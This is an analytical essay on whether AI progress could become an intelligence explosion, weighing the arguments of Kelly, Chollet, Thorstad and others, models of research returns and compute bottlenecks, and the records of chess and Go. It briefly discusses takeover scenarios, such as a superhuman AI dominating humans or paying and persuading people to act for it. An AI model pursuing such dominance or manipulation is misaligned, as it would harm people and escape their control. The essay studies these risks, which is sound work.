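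Russell argues that a machine could dominate people without surpassing them on every dimension of intelligence. His 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, "smarter than a chimpanzee" would therefore be meaningless too, yet chimpanzees survive only because we allow it. The example shows that one species can dominate another while being worse at something important. But it doesn't show which abilities a machine would need, or whether it would get them. Being better at arithmetic isn't enough, since calculators have been far better at it than people for decades.

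*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, describes another reply. It is a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues that parodies the usual arguments against superintelligence by using them to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size also has several dimensions, so it is unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet obviously is. The parody works well against the claim that such comparisons never make sense. It is less helpful for judging the first machines to surpass people in some fields, because they may be as hard to compare with people overall as the snake is.

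Kelly also denies that people have general-purpose minds. François Chollet, creator of the deep learning library Keras, defends a similar view in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with examples about predicting coin flips.

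A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular biased coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the results instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a chance of heads equal to

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

For example, after 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about 67%. After a few hundred flips, the rule predicts the 73% coin nearly as well as the fixed rule does, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a person notices the pattern and predicts each flip, while Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads.

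None of these methods would help in a world without patterns, but our world has them. So one mind can be more general than another in our world, even though the theorem is true. It is less clear how much more general than people a mind could be. Yudkowsky's most general example, Solomonoff induction, can learn any pattern that a short program could generate, but no real computer can run it.

### Gains that stay in one ability

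Even if comparisons between minds make sense, that is not enough for an intelligence explosion. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, argues that Bostrom's book switches between three meanings of "intelligence": the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do; a quantity on a single scale; and skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end.

James Fodor thinks the case for an intelligence explosion depends on switching from the broad meaning of intelligence to the single scale. The argument uses the broad meaning when it says that a machine better than people at all mental tasks will be better at designing AI, since that is a mental task. Bostrom's equation then makes intelligence grow at a rate that depends on its current level, which requires a single quantity. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, there may be no such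 quantity to put in the equation. But if it is one quantity, similar to IQ, a machine could have a great deal of it and still be useless at designing AI.

A commenter on Fodor's post replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once. Bostrom expects AI systems to have uneven skills. According to *Superintelligence 8*, another session of Grace's reading group, he suggests that an AI with strong research skills could use them to build the social skills it lacked. In this version of the argument, only skill at AI research has to be self-reinforcing, and the machine uses that skill to improve its other abilities.

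As with Chalmers's G and H, the link between abilities could then be quite weak. Suppose a machine's programming ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. Each unit of programming ability it gains adds only a hundredth of a unit to its skill at persuasion, which also starts at 1. After n years, its skill at persuasion is

1 + (2^n − 1)/100.

| Years | Programming | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
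| 5 | 32 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 128 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 165 |

For the first five years, the machine looks like one of Kelly's lopsided minds. By the fourteenth year, its persuasion has improved enormously but remains far behind its programming. A weak link between the two skills therefore delays the spread of gains but doesn't prevent it, as long as programming keeps improving. If programming levels off after five years, persuasion levels off at 1.3. If learning to persuade takes practice on real people, better programming may not improve persuasion at all.

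In people, different abilities tend to go together. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence with physical strength. Arm muscles and leg muscles are separate, but age, hormones and training affect them all, so people with strong arms usually have strong legs. But these causes belong to human bodies, and MIRI sees no obvious reason to expect that a measure of general ability would be as informative for machines as it is for people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that these scores don't show the broad competence they might suggest in a person.

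Kelly doubts that one mind could be best at everything because engineers always face trade-offs. A mind like a Swiss Army knife would do many things fairly well but none very well. Trade-offs are severe when resources are fixed, as they are for a brain, but they matter less to a company that can buy more computers. The company can run a chess program and a translation program side by side and use whichever it needs.

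Something still has to choose between the programs and combine their results. Fodor argues in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* that getting many specialised subsystems to work together would take a lot of trial and error. He is probably right, but this is a reason to expect a slower takeoff. He agrees with Bostrom that superhuman AI will quite likely arrive eventually, even if it takes decades or a century. He mainly rejects the idea that the final stage could take days or hours.

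### From intelligence to power

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questions what greater intelligence would achieve. Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice. Davis asks what would follow if it compared to us more as an elephant compares to a mouse. He also points out that extra speed only saves time, since a machine can do anything a machine ten times as fast can do if it is given ten times as long.

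MIRI answers that a fast machine is dangerous because it saves time. Scientists who thought a million times as fast as people could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. No two animals differ by nearly this much, so we can learn little about such a machine by comparing an elephant with a mouse.

The figures assume that only thinking takes time. MIRI concedes that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, building the accelerator may matter more than how fast the machine thinks. If 1% of the time spent on science is unavoidable waiting, such as for cells to grow or builders to finish, even instant thinking would speed up science only a hundredfold. 115 years of progress would then take about fourteen months instead of an hour.

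That would still leave human scientists far behind. But Kelly believes that thinking is only part of science, "maybe even a small part", and he calls the belief that more thinking would solve everything "thinkism". If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for results, instant thinking would only double its pace. Pure mathematics presumably involves little waiting and the study of ageing a lot, so the same machine could speed up some fields much more than others.

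Chollet goes further than Davis and argues that intelligence itself depends on its surroundings. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that our environment, not our brain, currently limits our intelligence, and that much of human intelligence is outside the brain, in our civilisation. He doubts that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. He also cites children who grew up in the wild and could not learn language when they returned to society. If he is right, a better brain alone might achieve very little.

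Yudkowsky replies that human children have always had adults around them, so natural selection didn't favour brains that could develop without adults. The failure of wild children therefore doesn't show that engineers couldn't build a mind that managed alone. He also argues that our minds are not tied very closely to the place where they evolved, since people can walk on the Moon and an octopus can't. These replies answer Chollet's examples well, but they don't answer his point that much of what makes people capable comes from civilisation.

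That point also complicates Russell's chimpanzee example. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant thought that a human 20,000 years ago was closer in capability to a chimpanzee than to a modern person with the internet. Another answered that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both seem right. Human brains gave people an early advantage, but most of today's gap comes from thousands of years of storing and passing on knowledge.

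A machine wouldn't have to repeat those years, because it can learn from what people have written, and that helps it catch up with us. But to get as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees, it might have to add thousands of years' worth of new knowledge, some of which would require experiments. This is a stronger objection to a sudden leap in power than to a machine somewhat better than the best scientists.

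### Tasks with little room above people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more specific objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that machines can far exceed people at chess, but think that few real-world tasks leave so much room for improvement. In many tasks, unavoidable errors due to chance limit how well anyone can do, and they believe that people are already close to this limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

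The idea of unavoidable error is easy to make precise for forecasting. A common measure is the Brier score. To calculate it, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

A slightly mistaken forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. The best possible forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, which is only 0.01 better, and no amount of intelligence can reduce it further.

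But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that half of these "70%" events really have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, and that a machine can tell them apart because it has read every local newspaper. Its expected score is 0.09 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, an average of 0.17. Part of the error that looked unavoidable was therefore due to missing information. Some randomness remains, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is a limit, but it need not be at the current accuracy of human forecasters.

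AI Futures Project makes a similar reply from history. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters available. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams and software for combining forecasts improved the results again. At each stage, an observer could have mistaken the best performance so far for the limit. AI Futures Project grants that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most fields, and doesn't estimate how much room is left. The history is a good reason not to put the limit exactly at human level, but a machine could surpass human forecasters without gaining much advantage.

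*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the two predictions have already been falsified or soon will be. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams with tools, so a model that beat a single good forecaster would not refute it.

### The uneven abilities of AI models

Kelly was right that machine abilities would be uneven. Language models can absorb far more text than any person could, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel found in February 2026 that AI systems still struggled with things most people do easily, such as reliably interpreting everyday scenes and handling objects with dexterity.

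They call this mixture "strange intelligence", and expect people to keep some strengths for as long as human minds and machines work differently. They also repeat a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard, because its mix of abilities may never match ours along the way.

A strange mistake is weak evidence about a system's other abilities. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways that nobody would notice, and some critics concluded that such programs had not learned the concepts behind the labels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody thinks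 this shows that we lack general intelligence.

Kelly's prediction that none of the new minds would be general-purpose has held up less well. He expected hundreds of kinds of AI, many of them built for narrow jobs. Language models have uneven abilities, but they aren't limited to one kind of work. AI Futures Project cites a study that found 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says lawyers and programmers also use language models heavily. Wide use doesn't prove that a model is good at all these jobs, but a narrow tool would be useless for most of them.

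A list of strengths and weaknesses from a single date doesn't show whether the gaps between them are closing. Test scores from several dates would help, but percentages can mislead. A score near 100% has almost no room to rise, so a model's weaker abilities will appear to catch up even if its strongest ones are still improving quickly.

To move past human level, a machine must surpass the best humans even in its weaker abilities, but those abilities can still lag far behind its stronger ones. Suppose the best human scores 100 in both mathematics and handling objects, on scales with no upper limit. A machine that goes from 200 and 60 to 1,000 and 110 is now better than the best human in both fields instead of one, even though the gap between its scores has grown from 140 to 890.

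An AI that was superhuman at strategy but physically clumsy could still be dangerous, because it could pay or persuade people to do the physical work. Clumsiness would be more of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion that depended on new chip factories and power stations. Until robots can build those, the AI would have to wait for human workers, however good it was at mathematics.

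## Thorstad's objection that improvements get harder to find

Kelly doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that could grow. Thorstad is willing to grant that it is, and that machines may come close to human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he disputes how far and how fast they would improve after that.

The singularity hypothesis is that an intelligence explosion will continue, at an accelerating rate, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control humanity's future. Two defenders Thorstad cites set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times human level, which is far more than the step from human-level to superhuman AI requires.

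Even exponential growth may be too slow for the hypothesis. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Many defenders therefore assume faster-than-exponential growth, as Bostrom does in his worked example. Thorstad warns that such growth rarely lasts. A famous 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the projections he cites show the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

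Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use the same history as an example of accelerating growth. World population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Both uses are fair, because the acceleration ended, but only after the population had grown 32-fold. If machine intelligence followed the same course from human level, Thorstad's hypothesis would be false, but people would still be far behind the machines.

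Thorstad acknowledges that some writers now argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion, but he says they must show how less powerful machines could destroy or permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis: it needs unusually strong evidence, good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow the whole process, limited resources and physical laws constrain improvement, and intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.

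### Fewer fish in the pond

The demand for strong evidence rests on how unlikely the hypothesis is before anyone looks at the details. The demand seems fair for the claim that intelligence will rise a thousandfold, but less fair for the claim that machines will pass human level, because anyone who expects them to stop there also has to explain why.

Thorstad compares the search for ideas to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish get caught first, and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought about half as much growth. His example closest to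 AI is the eighteenfold rise in the research needed to double the capacity of computer chips.

Thorstad concedes that AI researchers would have one advantage, because human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute, and machines are good at storing knowledge. But he says improvements get harder to find mainly because the easy discoveries have already been made, which would be as true for AI researchers as for human ones.

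This is convincing, but a better AI system can help to build its successor, whereas a new drug does not help chemists look for the next one. So research effort may grow along with the difficulty of finding improvements, and the outcome depends on which grows faster.

### What r measures

Researchers who model this race use a number called r. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines r as the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. Here, software doubles when the same computers can do twice as much useful thinking, for instance by running twice as many copies of an AI researcher.

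In their example, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs eighteen. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If the later doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit into eight months.

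Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the number of papers needed rises faster than the number of AIs writing them.

In general, if C is all the research done so far, software is proportional to C^r. To double the software, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AIs do that work, which means that the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

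2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is 1, the factor is 1 and growth is exponential, as in Bostrom's equation with constant recalcitrance. Growth accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. The table uses Eth and Davidson's assumption that the first doubling takes a month once AI does all the research.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for three doublings | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
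|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 7 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.2 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.7 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2 months | 2.7 months |

So an r below 1 rules out an explosion but still allows a lot of fast progress. At an r of 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. These speeds depend heavily on the guess that the first doubling takes a month. If it takes a year, every time in the table is twelve times as long, and a thousandfold improvement at 0.7 takes over fifty years.

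Thorstad's figure for computer chips, which meant falling recalcitrance when capacity was counted in transistors, also gives an r well above 1. Research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts doubled every two years, or 21 or 22 times in all. Each doubling therefore took about 14% more research than the last, whereas an r of 1 would have required 100% more. This implies an r of about 5, so progress would have accelerated if chips had been designing chips. Eth and Davidson cite earlier estimates by Davidson of about 7 for computer hardware over the long run and about 5 for AI chips, but they warn that both may be too high because manufacturers also learned by making more chips.

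Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of the hypothesis build falling productivity into their models, but replies that even a small decline becomes large over many rounds. That is true, but the workforce also grows over those rounds. His argument needs evidence that r is below 1 for AI, and examples of ideas getting harder to find don't provide it.

### Estimates of r

People can estimate r today, while humans still do most of the research, by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the growth in the efficiency of running AI models at 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold. Staff at the leading companies grew by 0.86 on the same scale, or about 2.4-fold. Then

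r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

Other estimates start from particular kinds of software. Eth and Davidson draw on several estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Davidson and colleagues report one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who try to include new abilities as well as efficiency. The estimate for language models comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

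| Source | What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, including new abilities | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, and most of the ranges include 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess was between 1 and 4. Davidson and colleagues give a lower range, 0.5 to 2, after allowing for the computing power that experiments need. They think it is about 50% likely that improvements in software alone would accelerate.

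The data behind these numbers are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort on language models by the number of published papers on language processing. This leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as a technique for connecting the layers of a network, which came largely from work on images. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academics. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it might raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for software, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

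A more basic worry is that economists designed these models for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Nobody has seen what happens when it grows a thousandfold. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an unlimited number of researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish, whereas the standard model, taken literally, implies that they would make unlimited progress instantly.

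The best available estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold, so the reasonable position is to be unsure about the hypothesis. This gives Thorstad reason to resist anyone who is confident of an explosion, but it gives much less support to his own view that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false.

### The part of the process that stays slow

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is that one slow part can hold back a whole process, as waiting for experiments would hold back MIRI's fast-thinking scientists. Suppose that nine-tenths of the work can go s times faster and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all. If the whole process used to take one unit of time, it now takes 0.1 + 0.9/s, so its overall speed rises by a factor of

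1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/s).

The process runs 5.3 times as fast at s = 10 and 9.2 times as fast at s = 100, and the speedup stays below 10 times however large s becomes.

That is a real obstacle to an explosion, but if human researchers would have taken thirty years to get from an average person's level to beyond the best human's, a process ten times as fast would take three. The ceiling on the speedup also rises as machines learn to do more of the work. If they take over half of the remaining tenth, it doubles from 10 to 20.

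Tadepalli's model shows that the ceiling depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited computing power to do them with, research can rise by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. With α at 0.9 and no substitution, so that σ is zero, the formula gives Thorstad's factor of 10. With σ at 0.61, a value Tadepalli takes from a model of automation by Epoch AI, the ceiling is about 370. A lab with very good code and analysis, for example, might get by with less human judgement about which experiments to run.

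An explosion would require AI to take over new tasks quickly enough, as well as become more efficient at tasks it can already do. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for the spread of AI to new tasks, which also has to exceed 1, and estimates it at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the simulations only sample from uncertain published figures. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. If that is right, tasks that only people can do are a less serious bottleneck than Thorstad's example suggests, and the difficulty of finding further improvements is the more serious one.

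### Can researchers replace computing power?

Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power, a bottleneck that may matter more than human labour. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. If the supply stays fixed, a million new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should respond by using much more computing power per employee. The size of the response gives an elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can keep progress going without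 extra computing power, but if it is below 1, they eventually reach a limit.

They estimated the elasticity in two ways and got opposite answers. When they used total computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which means researchers could replace computing power quite easily. But the companies' largest models were growing too, and an experiment may be informative only if it is close to the size of those models. When they instead counted how many experiments of that size the computing power could run, computing had become more expensive relative to wages, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

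Neither number deserves much confidence. The study used only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. It had no direct figures for research computing, so it assumed this was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. It says the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong if that ratio has changed. The study is useful mainly because it shows that people need to find out whether small experiments can predict how large models will behave.

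Eth and Davidson are fairly optimistic about this. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from test models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. A company with enough computing power for one full-sized experiment could run a thousand at that scale. Better software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. But that reduction disappears if companies use better software to build more powerful models and experiments have to keep up with them.

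Ho and Whitfill's calculation falls between these extremes. They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing. On a standard assumption about how researchers and computing combine, adding researchers alone then has a third of the effect of increasing both together, so r falls to a third of its value. This takes all their estimates below 1. Their figure for language models, for example, falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, so each doubling of software would take around 50% longer than the last.

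This is the best support for Thorstad in the economists' work, although it comes from people who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. They think the question is still open, and propose experiments such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

### More chips and more money

Computing power would not stay fixed forever, because AI could also help design and build chips. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that better chip design alone would be enough to make progress accelerate at about 65%, and the chance that automated chip production alone would be enough at about 80%. They call these numbers very rough. To judge several feedback loops together, they add the loops' r values. If software had an r of 0.6 and chip design had an r of 0.7, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, with an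 r of 1.3.

This answers the claim that a shortage of chips would end the process, but the process would still be slower, because robots have to build factories and the factories have to produce chips before anyone can use them. Thorstad's version of the objection allows for this, since he accepts that people may speed up mining, construction and power generation. He denies only that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

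A different calculation asks whether AI already contributes enough to its own improvement for progress to accelerate with no extra staff or computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities:

- The return to research, which is r under another name. They put it at about 1.
- The gain in research productivity when a model scores one point higher on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. They estimate this very roughly at 9%, or 0.09.
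- The number of points a model gains when its algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5.

The product is about 0.6, and it would have to be more than 1 for progress to accelerate. That would require a productivity gain of about 15% per point instead of 9%. They add that the gain has been rising, so the threshold might not be far off.

Their model builds on a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and others, which includes economic feedback loops. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. A company with rising sales can benefit from this loop long before AI changes the economy as a whole.

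### Physical limits and missing data

Some limits would remain even with plenty of money. Thorstad says that engineers can push only so much energy through a chip before it overheats, that new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He is surely right that no process can grow forever.

But these limits would have to be close to human level to stop AI from surpassing it, and Eth and Davidson give a reason to doubt that they are. They assume the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which comes to 10^24 over the roughly 10^9 seconds from birth to productive adulthood. In early 2025, developers were using close to 10^26 operations to train their largest models, about a hundred times as many. If the estimate for the brain is even roughly right, computers could learn far more efficiently than they do now, on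 existing chips.

The data scientist Sebastian Benthall finds a limit in the need for information. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), he argues that skill at prediction is an essential part of intelligence, and that a machine can't improve it much by redesigning itself. He describes an ideal reasoner that uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable a hypothesis H is after seeing data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) ÷ P(D).

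The reasoner could do the calculation more accurately until it made no errors, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It can't improve P(H), its belief before seeing any data, by thinking harder, since it has nothing yet to think about. Any further improvement has to come from better data, which it must get from the world.

A medical test shows what he means. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. After one positive result, the chance that a patient is ill is

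(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

A superintelligence with only this information would also put the chance at 8%. If the tests' errors are independent, a second positive result raises the chance to 45%, and a third raises it to 88%. An ordinary doctor with three test results would therefore know more about the patient than a superintelligence with one.

The argument rightly corrects the idea that a machine could become all-knowing by editing its own code, but it doesn't show that the limits are near human level. People are poor at this sort of calculation and ignore most of the data they already have, so a machine could do much better than any of us before it reached the ideal. It could also choose its tests well, or ask people to run more. Benthall says his argument is not decisive, although he thinks concern about AI would be better directed at who controls data.

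### More thinking and better thinking

Thorstad's remaining reason is the pattern he cited against Bostrom, in which exponential growth in computing power brings only steady gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, a thousandfold improvement in software, which is about ten doublings, would raise intelligence by ten equal steps rather than a thousandfold.

This is a strong objection to the idea of a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person. It is a weaker objection to the models based on r, which mostly measure how much research AI can do. Twice as many AI researchers can do roughly twice as much work, even if none of them is cleverer. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, so performance accelerates even if every doubling adds the same gain. The gains arrive more and more slowly if r is below 1, and Thorstad's two objections then reinforce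 each other.

However, more researchers may not make up for less able ones. Tadepalli says that on the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. Ho and Whitfill similarly doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would have much effect on the world. A high r for efficiency gives us more machines of the kind we have, so at least some of the research has to produce better machines if AI is to pass the best humans in each field.

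The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reply in *Artificial Intelligence* that neither Thorstad nor the defenders of an intelligence explosion have made a fully convincing case. They agree that Chalmers's proportionality thesis needs more evidence, but call it "less outlandish than it may at first seem". In their more modest version, a system that is 10% more intelligent need not design its successor. It might give human engineers an idea for a different system, and they might need years of trial and error to make that system 10% better at designing AI.

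This makes the thesis easier to believe, but it no longer implies that improvement will be fast. If each of Chalmers's rounds took five years, Thorstad would have little reason to object, yet a machine that started level with the best human would still be 21% ahead after ten years.

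## Chess and Go

The arguments so far rely on models of research that machines have barely begun to do. Chess and Go offer firmer evidence, because machines have already crossed the whole human range in both games. The records show how long this took and whether anything unusual happened when machines reached the level of the best player.

### Half a century in chess

Alan Turing devised a chess program in the early 1950s, before any computer could run it. According to Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, working out each move by hand took 15 to 30 minutes, and the program looked only two moves ahead. Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 could play a full game on a computer, at a pace that the Internet Chess Club (2025) puts at eight minutes a move. The main milestones after that were:

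| Year | Program | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | Played full games at about beginner level |
| 1967 | MacHack | Entered a tournament, with one draw and four losses |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Beat a grandmaster in tournament play |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | Reached a higher rating than any human |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | Learned chess from the rules alone and beat a champion program |

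AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) concludes that machines spent about 49 years in the human range, from Bernstein's program to Rybka. It doesn't use Deep Blue's win as the endpoint because winning one match does not show that the machine was the better player overall.

### What a rating lead means

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player about 1,500, and the human record is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

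1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

The formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6 against Kasparov, or 58%, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points. Six games are far too few to establish a lead that small, so AI Impacts is right to be cautious.

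Ratings from different groups of players are hard to compare, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. If somebody added 300 points to every computer's rating, the predictions for games between computers would stay the same, but every computer would seem much stronger relative to people. Only games between people and computers can align the two scales, and strong programs now play mostly against other programs. Built In's *The Evolution of Chess AI* warns that engine ratings are not the same as those of the international chess federation.

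The best chess program in July 2020 had a rating of 3,558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's record. If the ratings are taken literally, the program's expected score against a player with Carlsen's record rating is 98%. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, but nobody doubts that the program would win.

AI Impacts' figures, read with the same caution, show no sign that chess programs slowed down or suddenly sped up as they passed the best human. The best rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then by another 656 points by 2020, or 47 a year. The small difference between the two rates means little, because the starting figure comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

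### Go

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that Go programs spent over thirty years in the human range. The first program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs were better than human beginners. Estimates of the early programs' skill are informed guesses, because the programs rarely played in human tournaments.

Go is harder for computers than chess because it has so many more possible moves. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go.

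A 2006 method called Monte Carlo tree search made Go programs much stronger by sampling some of the possible continuations instead of trying to examine them all. But the computer scientist Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that programs then stayed around the level of a strong amateur for years, and that experts thought grandmaster play was at least a decade away.

AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, then went from beating a professional to beating the world's top-ranked player in 19 months. It defeated the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. Part of this improvement came from more powerful hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo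 used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui.

AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie in May 2017, but three games are too few to prove that it was the better player. Grace argues that a machine had nevertheless surpassed him by the end of that year. In October, a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points. The new version was therefore better than Ke Jie unless the May version was more than 363 points worse than him, which is hard to believe given its three wins.

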